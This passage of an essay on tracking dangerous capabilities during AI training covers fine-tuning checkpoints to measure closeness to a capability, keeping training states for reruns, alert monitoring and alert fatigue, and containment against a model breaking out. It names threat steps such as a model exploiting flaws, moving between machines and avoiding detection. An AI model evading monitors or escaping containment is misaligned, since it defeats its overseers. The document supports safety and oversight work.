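Two checkpoints can both score zero on a task even though one is closer to success. A developer can find out which by fine-tuning a copy of each on the task and recording how many examples it needs to reach a fixed score. Suppose the checkpoint at 20% of the run needs 10,000 examples, the one at 40% needs 1,000 and the one at 60% needs 100. The model is getting closer to the capability, although its score without fine-tuning has not changed. This method applies the idea behind Snell's forecasts within a single training run.

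Fine-tuning may teach the capability instead of revealing how close the model already was to it, so the developer needs a comparison, and a small model trained without the relevant text would be a good one. O'Brien's filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing biology, so an ordinary model of the same size that reached the same score in 100 steps would already have had most of the necessary knowledge before fine-tuning.

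This measure also guards against weak elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A falling number of examples would help show how far the model's ability might exceed that bound.

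Elicitation can take little compute. A thousand examples of a thousand tokens each total a million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions. Elicitation that uses reinforcement learning takes far more compute. Anthropic's first policy mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation, and doing that at 14 checkpoints would add about 14% to the compute used for a run.

Safety is the more serious problem. Each fine-tuned copy is more dangerous than the checkpoint it came from, and the examples used to fine-tune it may be dangerous too. For biological weapons, developers would have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills, which makes the measurement less direct. It makes sense to start with the ability to find software flaws, because developers can use flaws that have already been repaired.

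### Treating anomalies as evidence

Lenski's group first took the cloudy flask for contamination, and AI developers also tend to treat anomalies in training as faults. When the loss spiked during the training of PaLM in 2022, Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This was a reasonable repair, and most spikes probably have ordinary numerical causes. But if a team deletes its records of the abandoned steps, it can't check whether a particular spike had such a cause.

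Fully investigating every oddity would stop training. It takes less work to save the training state before and after the anomaly and run the automated tests on both before rolling back. The same rule applies to an implausibly high test score, which often comes from a broken test or from test questions that leaked into the training data. Rerunning the test on new questions distinguishes these errors from a real gain.

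For the most serious behaviour, OpenAI now treats an alert as real until staff establish that it is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. That figure excludes the compute used to update the weights, so monitoring takes a smaller share of total training compute. This overhead seems justified where a model can run code and reach a network. It would be hard to justify in pretraining, where the model takes no actions and close tests of saved checkpoints are more useful.

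Too many false alarms would soon tempt staff to dismiss alerts without looking. If one episode in 100,000 set off a false alert and a run produced a million episodes a day, staff would have to clear ten alerts daily, each within 30 minutes. Developers could reduce this risk by recording what caused each false alarm and by checking from time to time whether staff notice a real alert planted among the false ones.

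### Keeping what a rerun would need

Reruns need the full training state, not just the weights. With AdamW, this usually takes about 12 bytes per weight, four for the weight itself and eight for the two running averages. The rest of the state takes up almost no space. A copy for testing takes about two bytes per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, 100 full states would fill 1,200 terabytes. At a cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost roughly $290,000 a year, or 0.15% of the cost of a $200 million run.

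Security is again a bigger concern than storage, because every saved state is another copy that someone could steal. Keeping the states encrypted and offline would reduce this risk but make access slower.

Reinforcement learning requires more records because its course depends on the attempts the model happened to make and on the software environments and graders, which developers often change during a run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI's guidelines address part of this: they call for tamper-proof records of all the model's interactions in reinforcement learning, tests and internal use. Researchers can search such records for the first appearance of a behaviour, as they would search fossils, but they cannot restart training from them the way biologists restart evolution from frozen bacteria.

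Under the guidelines, researchers should also trace serious misbehaviour to its cause by removing parts of the training or sampling it again. This comes close to a replay experiment, and saved copies of the full training state would make it much easier. Twenty short branches from one checkpoint can use as much compute as a complete run, so a developer would have to reserve them for serious cases, or branch only the last stretch before the behaviour appeared. But the developer would have to decide to keep the states before knowing which ones will matter, just as Lenski's laboratory had been freezing samples for 15 years when the flask turned cloudy.

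### A run that happens once

One objection is that these measures all borrow from experiments with many populations, while a frontier training run happens once. A developer cannot estimate from one run how often a capability would appear. The worst possible outcome may also be one that no model has ever shown, and in that case neither replays nor forecasts from precursors would be possible.

The objection is partly correct. Frequent testing won't find a capability that nobody thought to test for, and small models may never show the capabilities that matter most. Even if an outcome doesn't occur in 20 reruns, its chance could still be as high as 14%, which is too high if the outcome is a catastrophe.

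But only the reruns depend on repetition, so close tests, fine-tuned copies and saved anomalies are still useful within a single run. Developers can also break some outcomes they haven't seen into parts they have. For example, a model that attacks a network without help has to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, move between machines and avoid detection, and developers can test each step separately. As with Ferguson and Lalejini's highest-scoring failures, a model may improve at the steps without becoming able to carry out the whole attack, so these tests are better for noticing that a model is getting closer than for ruling an attack out.

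Developers can also use the record of one training run to anticipate the next. If two successive models gain a skill at similar points in training and after similar signs, the developer has some reason to expect the same of a third. If the third model doesn't follow the pattern, the developer has a clear anomaly to investigate.

Developers have to rely on containment for outcomes that nobody has imagined. OpenAI now aims to isolate its research systems so that one successful break-in does not give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. This protection works whether or not anyone predicted the capability, as long as it is already in place. Security should therefore match what the model might be able to do by the next test, not what it could do at the last one. If tests are far apart, developers should guard a model as though it had already made the largest jump they cannot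 rule out. More frequent tests narrow the range of possible jumps, so a developer that finds strict security expensive has a reason to pay for more frequent testing.
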